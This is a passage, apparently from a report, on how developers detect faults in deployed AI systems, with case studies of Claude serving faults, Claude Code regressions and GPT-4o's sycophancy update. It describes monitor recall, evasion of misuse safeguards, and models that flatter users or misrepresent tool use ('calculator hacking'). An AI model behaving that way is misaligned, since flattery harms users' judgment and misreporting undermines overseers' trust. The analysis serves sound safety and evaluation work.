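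Another method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates a score after every case. Suppose the old version is known from long experience to succeed 90% of the time, and the developer wants to know whether the new version's rate has fallen to 87%. The score starts at zero. Each failure adds 0.262, the logarithm of 0.13/0.10, because failures are more likely if quality has fallen. Each success subtracts 0.034. Staff conclude that quality has fallen if the score reaches 2.77, and that it has not if the score drops to −1.56.

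These limits give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. When the true rate is 87%, the test needs about 410 cases on average, whereas a fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 670. An individual test may still run longer than the fixed-sample one, and a smaller fall usually takes longer to detect.

For a service that runs indefinitely, engineers can use a variant that has no lower limit and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. Without the reset, months of good results could push the score so low that a new fault would take weeks to bring it back up. This variant eventually raises a false alarm even if nothing changes, so engineers set its upper limit based on how often they can tolerate false alarms.

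### Measuring recall with planted cases

A developer cannot calculate recall from its alerts alone, because the alerts don't show how many failures the monitor missed. Reviewers can estimate that number by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations if the failures are common. In the dosage example, however, the monitor misses one failure in every two million conversations, so reviewers would have to read about two million to find one.

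The usual way to estimate recall is to plant failures. Staff write or collect examples of a known fault and mix them into a copy of the traffic that the monitor receives, so that no user sees them. The share that the monitor flags is the estimate. If reviewers don't know which alerts come from planted cases, the exercise also tests whether a person would recognise the problem.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026) shows how to design such a test. It tests systems that look for discrepancies between translations of farm machinery manuals. The researchers planted 5,332 errors of six types, such as wrong numbers, wrong units and missing negations, and measured the share of each type that each system flagged. They also included 2,016 unmodified passages and 432 with edits that preserved the meaning. Without these harmless edits, a system that flagged every edited passage would seem to detect errors perfectly.

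Separate results for each type of failure are important because an average can hide a serious weakness. A monitor that catches 95% of one type and 5% of another has an average recall of 50% if the test contains equal numbers of both. In the million-conversation service, the expected wait to detect the second type would be 33 days, rather than the 3.3 days implied by the average.

The number of planted cases limits the precision of the estimate. If a monitor flags 50 out of 100, its true recall is probably between 40% and 60%, which means an expected wait of 2.8 to 4.2 days. A monitor that flags 30 out of 30 planted cases may still miss about one in ten.

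A larger source of error is that planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones. Their writers can include only the faults they have imagined, and may make them too obvious. Past incidents make more realistic test cases. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have detected "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

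Published figures for the recall of monitors in real use are scarce. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports OpenAI's figure of 84% recall on a test set for a monitor that guarded its ChatGPT agent against misuse in 2025. The post warns that sophisticated users may get past the safeguards more often.

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covers more than 99.9% of this traffic, but that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how many real failures it misses. Many of the monitor's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. These alerts show that the monitor can flag such behaviour, but not how often it fails to.

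A monitor's recall can also change when the model does. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*), so a developer should not assume that recall measured on an old model applies to a new one.

### Why coverage is low

Developers often have good reasons not to observe all use. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT covered only users who shared their data, and it excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, the programming tool Codex and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. The study also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons, so it could not have revealed a fault that appears only when the model reads a spreadsheet.

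Business customers may forbid a developer from keeping their data. A monitor can still score each conversation and keep the score after the system deletes the conversation. But if the scores get worse, nobody can reread the conversations to find out why, so this preserves the third link in the chain and weakens the fourth. Even when a developer keeps the data, its staff may have limited access. Anthropic restricts how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback.

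Some customers run a model on their own machines, sometimes with no connection to outside networks. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report asked how anyone could monitor these installations securely. They also described employees who use AI through personal accounts their employers cannot see. On large services, different machines may each record part of a request, so the developer may have all the data without being able to reconstruct what happened. When a model's weights are open, the developer depends almost entirely on what other people choose to report.

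| Cause of the gap | What the developer may still learn | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users who decline to share data | Error counts and any feedback they choose to send | Recruit volunteers who use the system in similar ways |
| Customers whose data the developer cannot keep | Scores from a monitor that runs before deletion | Agree that the customer will investigate poor scores |
| Private installations | Whatever the customer reports | Let the customer run the monitor and return only totals |
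| Open weights | Public reports and outside research | Test more before release |

Analysing conversations in groups is one way to learn how people use an AI system without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio does this and shows the company's staff aggregated patterns. Rao and colleagues cite its developers' description of a trade-off between privacy and detail. A small group of conversations may reveal who took part, but a large group can hide a fault that affects only a few conversations. Clio also cannot determine with certainty what users intended, and its findings may not apply to other AI systems with different users.

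Asking users directly avoids some privacy problems but introduces a different bias. Workshop participants expected most people to ignore automatic surveys, and those who answered to be mainly unhappy users. The share of unhappy responses is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system fails, though a rise in complaints can still be a useful signal if the same kinds of people respond each week.

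A single coverage figure can be misleading because gaps in monitoring are not random. If monitoring covers all consumer conversations and no business ones, and consumers account for 60% of use, overall coverage is 60%. But coverage is zero for a fault in a tool that only businesses use, so the monitor will never flag it. Before releasing a change, the developer should estimate coverage for the people and tasks the change affects.

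### Two measures from engineering

Engineers in other industries also judge how easily they would notice a fault. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail and scores each one for detection, usually from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that existing checks are almost certain to detect the problem, and 10 means that they have almost no chance of detecting it. Teams consider this score alongside scores for severity and frequency.

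Manufacturers usually score the chance of detecting a fault before the product reaches the customer. An AI developer can use the same scale for detection after release, but it should keep the two scores separate, since a fault that is easy to find in a test may be almost invisible in live traffic. The scores are also only a ranking, so a score of 8 does not mean that a fault is twice as hard to detect as one with a score of 4. Two teams may score the same fault differently unless they agree on what each number means. An AI developer could define the scores by the expected wait, for instance as follows:

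| Detection score | Expected wait for the first flagged case |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Less than an hour |
| 3–4 | Up to a day |
| 5–6 | Up to a week |
| 7–8 | Up to two months |
| 9 | More than two months |
| 10 | No monitoring covers the failure |

On this scale, the dosage fault scores 5 or 6 after full release but 9 in the 1% canary. A fault that occurs only in private installations, where the developer has no monitoring, scores 10.

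The second measure applies to faults that only an inspection can reveal. If such a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it lasts on average for half the interval between inspections. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, uses this rule to estimate how often a safety device will be out of order when someone needs it. Suppose a shut-off valve has a 2% chance of failing unnoticed in any year, and engineers test it once a year. A failure lasts six months on average, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time. Testing it every month would reduce that to less than 0.1%.

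The same rule applies to a developer that reruns its evaluations on the live service every 30 days. A fault that begins at a random time, such as a server drifting from its intended settings, would last 15 days on average before the next run. But if the developer releases a faulty change just after a run, the fault lasts the full 30 days. Running the evaluations soon after each release avoids this delay.

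Inspections can also miss faults. If each inspection has an independent chance c of finding the fault and the interval is T days, a fault that begins at a random time lasts on average:

Average duration = T × (1/c − 1/2)

With 30 days between inspections, a fault lasts an average of 15 days if each inspection is certain to find it, 45 days if each has a 50% chance, and 105 days if each has a 25% chance. In the earlier worked example with no remaining harm, the pre-deployment test was worth one unit for each day a fault would last, so its value would rise from 15 units to 105 as the chance of detection per inspection fell from 100% to 25%. Weekly inspections with a 50% chance of finding the fault would reduce the average duration to 10.5 days.

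The formula is too optimistic when each inspection repeats the same questions. If none of those questions triggers the fault, later inspections will miss it too, however often they run. New questions at each inspection give the developer another chance to find the fault, but they make it harder to tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the questions. A developer can keep some questions fixed for comparison and replace the rest each time.

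## Faults that look like normal variation or like success

Some faults are obvious almost at once. If a change makes a service crash, return broken text or refuse ordinary questions, software can count the failures without judging the quality of any answer. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, or about 7,000 every ten minutes, and normally refuses a request in 1% of them. That is about 70 refusals every ten minutes. If a faulty update raises the rate to 5%, the next ten minutes bring about 350. This is far more than chance would explain, so an automatic alarm can go off before many people complain.

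Users can expose a failure this obvious without the developer's data. When ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had problems, To Thema Online's *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini* reported a sharp, simultaneous rise in complaints about them on the website Down Detector. The timing suggested a fault in their shared infrastructure.

A decline in answer quality rarely produces such a jump. In two incidents at Anthropic, normal variation in answers and complaints masked the faults. In a third incident, at OpenAI, the fault made users rate the model more highly.

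### Claude, August to September 2025

Three faults in Anthropic's serving systems overlapped in the late summer of 2025. The first began on August 5, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to read much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

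The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made Claude choose very unlikely words, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from the new code for selecting tokens, which exposed an older fault in the software that compiles programs for those chips. This older fault sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to give completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had masked it, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

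| Fault | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | First repair on September 4; complete on Anthropic's own service and Google Cloud by September 16, and on Amazon Bedrock by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Errors in token selection | August 25 or 26 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

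Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

The routing fault also affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one misrouted message. Some had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

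Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also did not run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. A test on a correctly configured server cannot detect whether users' requests are going to a different one.

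Anthropic does not explain why its canary releases failed to expose the faults. A likely reason for the routing fault is that it affected few requests. In the earlier example, detecting a fault that affected 0.8% of requests would have taken about 248,000 graded answers per version. On August 29, a routine traffic adjustment made the routing fault much worse, and staff had little reason to suspect that change.

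Anthropic's limits on reading users' conversations then slowed the diagnosis, because engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The token-selection fault was hard to reproduce anyway, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This test might well have caught the second fault before release, because software can easily count Thai characters in English answers. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. These measures address the routing fault more directly than a longer test before release would, because the worst phase of that fault began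 more than three weeks after the original error.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Three changes to Claude Code caused a similar confusion the following spring. One, made on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort to prevent very long waits that made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits on most tasks, and staff considered this a good trade. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company restored high effort on April 7, after 34 days. Staff had seen the loss of quality in testing but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

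The second change, on March 26, contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program deleted it again at every later turn. The model worked with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

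Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test all missed the error. Testers could trigger it only by continuing a session that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, including when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the error on April 10, after 15 days.

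Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the error, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better review before release might therefore have prevented the incident. But Anthropic ran this trial only on changes it already knew were faulty, so the results don't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily work.

The third change, on April 16, was the instruction to write shorter answers. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task required more detail. Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed the damage, but the company removed the instruction after four days because a broader evaluation showed the 3% drop. Opus 4.7 had been released on the same day as the instruction, so users who noticed a difference could easily have attributed it to the new model.

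Because the three changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a clearer pattern in systematic records. Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes. InfoQ also quotes a user who warned that in automated work, where nobody reads each answer, a drop in quality may stay hidden until a later task fails.

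Complaints can also increase when nobody has found a fault. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports a poll by the magazine Android Authority in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters thought Gemini had become worse in recent months. The voters were self-selected, and nobody measured the model's performance. Gemini can also switch between models depending on how difficult a request is, so a user may get weaker answers without a new release. A developer that treated every such poll as proof of a fault would withdraw many sound changes.

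### What the new rules for Claude Code can catch

Anthropic now requires broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. These would probably have caught the word limit, since the company eventually found it through such evaluations.

Soak periods are more useful for faults that take time to appear. The caching error appeared only after a user left a session and came back, which happens naturally during a week of limited use but rarely in a short test. A gradual rollout also lets staff compare complaints about the old and new versions over the same days.

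Anthropic promised these precautions only for changes that could make the model less capable, so staff have to recognise that risk beforehand. They knew that lowering effort involved a sacrifice, but they might have seen the caching change as simply saving time and computing. Anthropic's plan to have more of its staff use the exact public version does not depend on recognising the risk. It could still miss faults, because the display change hid the caching error even in tests of that version.

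### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users was in full use for about three days, from Friday, April 25, 2025, until the rollback began on Monday. Staff had recognised the problem by Sunday, and the rollback took about a day to complete.

The update had done well in testing, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers created many candidate versions and chose the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

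The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too readily, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company already had the evidence it needed and gave it too little weight. In either case, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

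The training process helps explain why the A/B test was misleading. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test also relied partly on this kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well, whatever else it had learned.

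### Harms that users enjoy

Experiments have since measured how far users' approval can diverge from their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or challenged them. Those whose model took their side felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

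Across the three experiments, people nevertheless rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher. In the conversation experiment, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

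A rating cannot expose this harm because it records how the answer seems to the person who receives it. Users have to realise that praise is undeserved before they can mark an answer down for it, but the answer has persuaded them that they deserve it. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The harm may also fall on somebody outside the conversation who cannot rate the answer, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

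The experiments mainly measured people's intentions shortly after a single exchange. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral answers as agreement. The results therefore do not establish how much harm the GPT-4o update did. They do show that the same cause can raise ratings and worsen judgment. When it does, a developer cannot treat approval as evidence that the harm is absent.

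### Why more data helps in only some cases

In the two Anthropic incidents, the faults made answers worse but were hard to detect, mostly because normal variation hid the difference. Testing more cases can make such a fault visible because random errors tend to cancel out as the sample grows. Better graders or a comparison limited to the affected requests can also make it visible.

When a measure favors a faulty version, collecting more of the same data makes the developer more likely to choose that version. Suppose users prefer a flattering new version to the old one in 55% of side-by-side comparisons. The flattering version has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 comparisons and about a 99.9% chance after 1,000. The larger sample measures users' preference more accurately, but it also makes the developer almost certain to choose the more harmful version.

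The developer needs a different measure in this case, such as expert judgments of the answers or a test on questions where agreement would be wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these people had, but the models still endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases on average. A developer could run the same test on the old and new versions of its model, and a higher rate for the new version would count against releasing it, even if users loved it.

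OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would comment on a model before release. It might learn more from written comments than from thumbs-up ratings. But if it only counted how many volunteers liked the model, it would repeat the mistake it made with the A/B test by relying on user approval.

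### Whether quick correction was enough

The developers could undo all of these changes, so how long the faults lasted depended mainly on how soon staff identified the change responsible. Until then, they had nothing specific to roll back. Faster rollback would hardly have shortened the caching error, which lasted 15 days. The misrouted Claude requests were a partial exception, because the fix took up to two weeks to reach every platform. With GPT-4o, detection and recovery each took about two days.

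In its account of the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI defends correcting such faults after release, arguing that evaluations cannot predict every problem, that real-world use helps reveal subtle ones such as changes in tone, and that it can then move quickly to fix them. The events partly support this. Weeks of preparation had not prevented the fault, public use revealed it within two days, and another month of the same tests would probably have added nothing.

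But two days is a long time for a service with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had. According to Infobae, one user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. If one in a million weekly users had acted on a harmful answer of this kind, that would have been 500 people, and the rollback could not have reversed their decisions.

The correction was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reverted to a version from late March, called GG, which was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. An older version would have been less flattering, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*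 (Goldman, 2025) reported at the time of the rollback that experts saw no easy fix.

Users quickly noticed HH's flattery because it was absurd. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Complaints led to the removal of this most conspicuous version, but a milder form of the same fault stayed in use for months. The public reaction to HH is therefore weak evidence that users would have objected to a subtler version.

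Relying on quick correction is reasonable when users are likely to notice a fault and the fault does little lasting harm. The word limit in Claude Code nearly met these conditions, although Anthropic found it during an investigation already under way. The case for relying on correction is much weaker for flattery, because many users welcomed it and a simple test could have measured it before release.

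### Comparing two versions before release

Developers can rely less on complaints if they compare the old and new versions directly. OpenAI now publishes such comparisons for some updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of emotional reliance, which the GPT-4o process had lacked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers mental health conversations with simulated users and performance in cases that real users had flagged.

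These tests can reveal an update's side effects. When OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna less flattering in October 2026, its score on MentalHealthBench, a set of mental health conversations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score had a standard error, or typical random error, of about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally uncertain and the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. According to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed criticized OpenAI for publishing no comparative results for flattery itself, so outsiders could not check whether the update had worked.

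A fixed test finds only what its designers thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for unpredicted differences between the old and new versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts, which the researchers sort into groups by topic. For each group, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, such as the new version giving more warnings. A second language model then reads new answers, without being told which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. The researchers keep a proposed difference only if these scores separate the two versions, and they use a statistical correction to limit false findings among the many proposals.

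To test the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. The method identified the personality in every run, even when the prompts were about other subjects. These deliberate personalities are probably easier to find than the slight effects of a typical update.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested similar methods that need only the models' answers, so outsiders can use them. They gave 1,000 prompts from real users to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented, such as a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% in the share of answers with tables. But the methods failed to detect that researchers had trained another model to assume its user was female, an assumption that almost never showed in its answers to ordinary prompts. Kempf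 and colleagues warn that nobody has tested these methods thoroughly enough to rely on them alone for safety audits.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for differences there. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a tool to identify patterns of internal activity present in one model and absent from another. They suggest that this comparison could have flagged the GPT-4o flattery before release, but they did not test this. In a simulation with known answers, their version of the tool found more of the real differences than earlier versions did, but it usually reported more false ones too.

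OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations predicts how often a known fault will occur. For faults whose frequency changed by at least half between models, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, on the categories that both methods covered. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 beat a simple rule in only 11 of 20 categories and were no more accurate overall. The rule was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases in 100,000, when the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service.

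Simulations can also find faults outside the model if they use enough of the real system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer service agents this way. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have found both changes in behaviour and a server setup that lacked the component for reading the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's routing and caching faults were also outside the model. They left the weights unchanged, so comparing weights alone could not have found them.

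A blind comparison would probably have shown that the new version of GPT-4o agreed with users more often. Someone would still have had to decide whether that was a fault, and the A/B results suggested that it was an improvement.

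## Rare, delayed, off-platform and concealed failures

The faults in Claude and GPT-4o left plenty of evidence in the companies' own data, though staff needed days or weeks to interpret it. Other failures leave little evidence there while the developer can still act. They may be too rare to show up, take months to develop, or do their damage on somebody else's platform. Some distort the records people would use to judge the system, and a few stay hidden even when people look for them. Monitoring is weak against all of these, but tests before release work much better against some than others.

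### Rare and severe failures

A safety test usually records only whether each answer was harmful. If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, the developer has learned little about what it will do with 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests by estimating each one's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe when tried once, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

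Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests is likely to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a pattern, which they use to estimate probabilities for requests too rare to appear in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line to rarer requests.

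Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%, or 10⁻². A tenfold increase in requests has moved the exponent a third of the way to zero, from −3 to −2. If this trend holds, the next two tenfold increases would move it to about −1.33 and then −0.89. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

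The researchers tested this method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst single request, 72% were within a factor of ten across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a few forecasts must have been far off. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

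Small chances of success can also add up over many requests. If an attacker sends 100,000 requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The forecasts assume that test requests resemble those that will arrive after release, but real attackers adapt to a model's refusals. The largest simulated deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas popular services handle billions of requests. Still, such a test can warn the developer before the first harmful answer reaches anyone. Monitoring can at best find that answer afterwards, which may be too late if the harm is severe.

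### Conversations about a mental health crisis

Some failures are rare as a share of traffic but affect many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
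| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of signs. The rows describe the users' condition and do not measure how often ChatGPT answered badly.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures greatly. Suppose that 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. Someone who counted flags would report about 1,090 cases, roughly eleven times the true number. If engineers halved the rate of false flags, the count would drop to about 590, and the problem would seem to have shrunk by nearly half although the users had not changed.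 Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

For these reasons OpenAI supplements live traffic data with tests on conversations that staff chose because they are likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Failures fell by 89% in this test, but by an estimated 65% in live traffic, according to OpenAI. The test made the improvement look larger than it was, perhaps because the same guidelines shaped both the training and the grading.

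Testing has an advantage over monitoring here because testers can deliberately choose hard cases. A random sample of a thousand messages would have about a 90% chance of containing no sign of psychosis or mania, while every conversation in the test is informative. However, the test cannot show what happened to the person after the conversation, which a relative or doctor might see but the developer usually does not.

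### Loss of skill

People who use an AI tool every day may get worse at doing the work without it. The developer's monitoring will not show this, because it records only work done with the tool.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. The researchers compared adenoma detection rates in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after, counting only procedures that doctors performed without it. This rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

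The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be small or large. The software's introduction was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. According to the review, the mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some or all of the difference, and the study covered one country and a short time. Doctors may also have reserved the software for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, which would leave healthier or easier-to-miss cases among the unaided procedures. The result is an early warning that needs confirmation.

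Even a fall of this size is hard for an individual doctor to notice. The sample-size formula for comparing two success rates gives about 820 procedures in each period for a reliable comparison. Each of these doctors performed about 40 unaided procedures every three months, so reaching 820 would take one doctor about five years. A hospital that pools its doctors' records can detect the fall much sooner, provided they still perform some procedures without the software.

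Withdrawing the software would make matters worse at first. While the software is running, it may compensate for what doctors miss, and their loss of skill harms patients only when they work without it. A rollback therefore exposes all patients to that loss at once, and doctors may need time or retraining to recover. The software could still do more good than harm. If it raised detection by six points when in use and lowered it by six points when absent, patients would benefit on average as long as doctors used it in more than half of procedures.

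A laboratory test of the software's accuracy could not reveal this effect, because the software works as intended. A long trial could reveal it if the developer introduced the software at randomly chosen hospitals first and all hospitals recorded their unaided results for six months or a year. Comparing the two groups would separate loss of skill from seasonal changes. But the developer would have to wait that long before general release, and other hospitals would go without a useful tool in the meantime.

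### Emotional dependence

Dependence on a chatbot also develops slowly, but more of the evidence passes through the developer's service. Staff can in principle see that someone spends more hours with ChatGPT each week or stops mentioning friends, but the individual messages may not look alarming. OpenAI says the warning signs of serious risk are subtle and sometimes spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation, and that recognizing them is a long-term challenge.

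In OpenAI's October 2025 tests of emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 97% of difficult conversations, up from 50%. These scores measure how the model answers a person who already seems attached to it, for instance whether it encourages them to see friends, but not whether the model makes people dependent. A model could give an acceptable answer every time and still be so pleasant to talk to that some users gradually withdraw from other people.

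To measure that, the developer would have to follow users for months, ideally with some randomly assigned to the older version. Thumbs-up ratings would help little, because dependent users may well be satisfied. A staged release with regular questions about users' lives outside the service is probably better than a short test or ordinary monitoring, although people who are ashamed of their dependence may not answer honestly.

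### Weapons misuse

If someone uses a model to help build a weapon, the developer can see the person's questions but not the laboratory work, and many of the questions will resemble a chemistry student's. The person may also get some of the help from other companies' models, which leaves each company with only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who abuse AI typically combine it with ordinary tools and may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

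Police or doctors may be the first to see the result of a failure, possibly long after the conversation, and they may never learn that a model contributed. The absence of known attacks is poor evidence of safety. Suppose a weakness in a model's safeguards creates a 5% chance of an attack each year. There is still a 95% chance that a given year passes without an attack, so one such year is little evidence that the weakness is absent.

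Tests before release work much better here, because experts can measure what the model can teach without waiting for anyone to use the knowledge. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing its weights. Monitoring can still catch people who ask openly for help, but it comes too late to establish whether the model should have been available to them.

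### Influence campaigns

Propaganda usually reaches people on news sites and social networks, not on the AI service used to write it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose operators had used ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the accounts.

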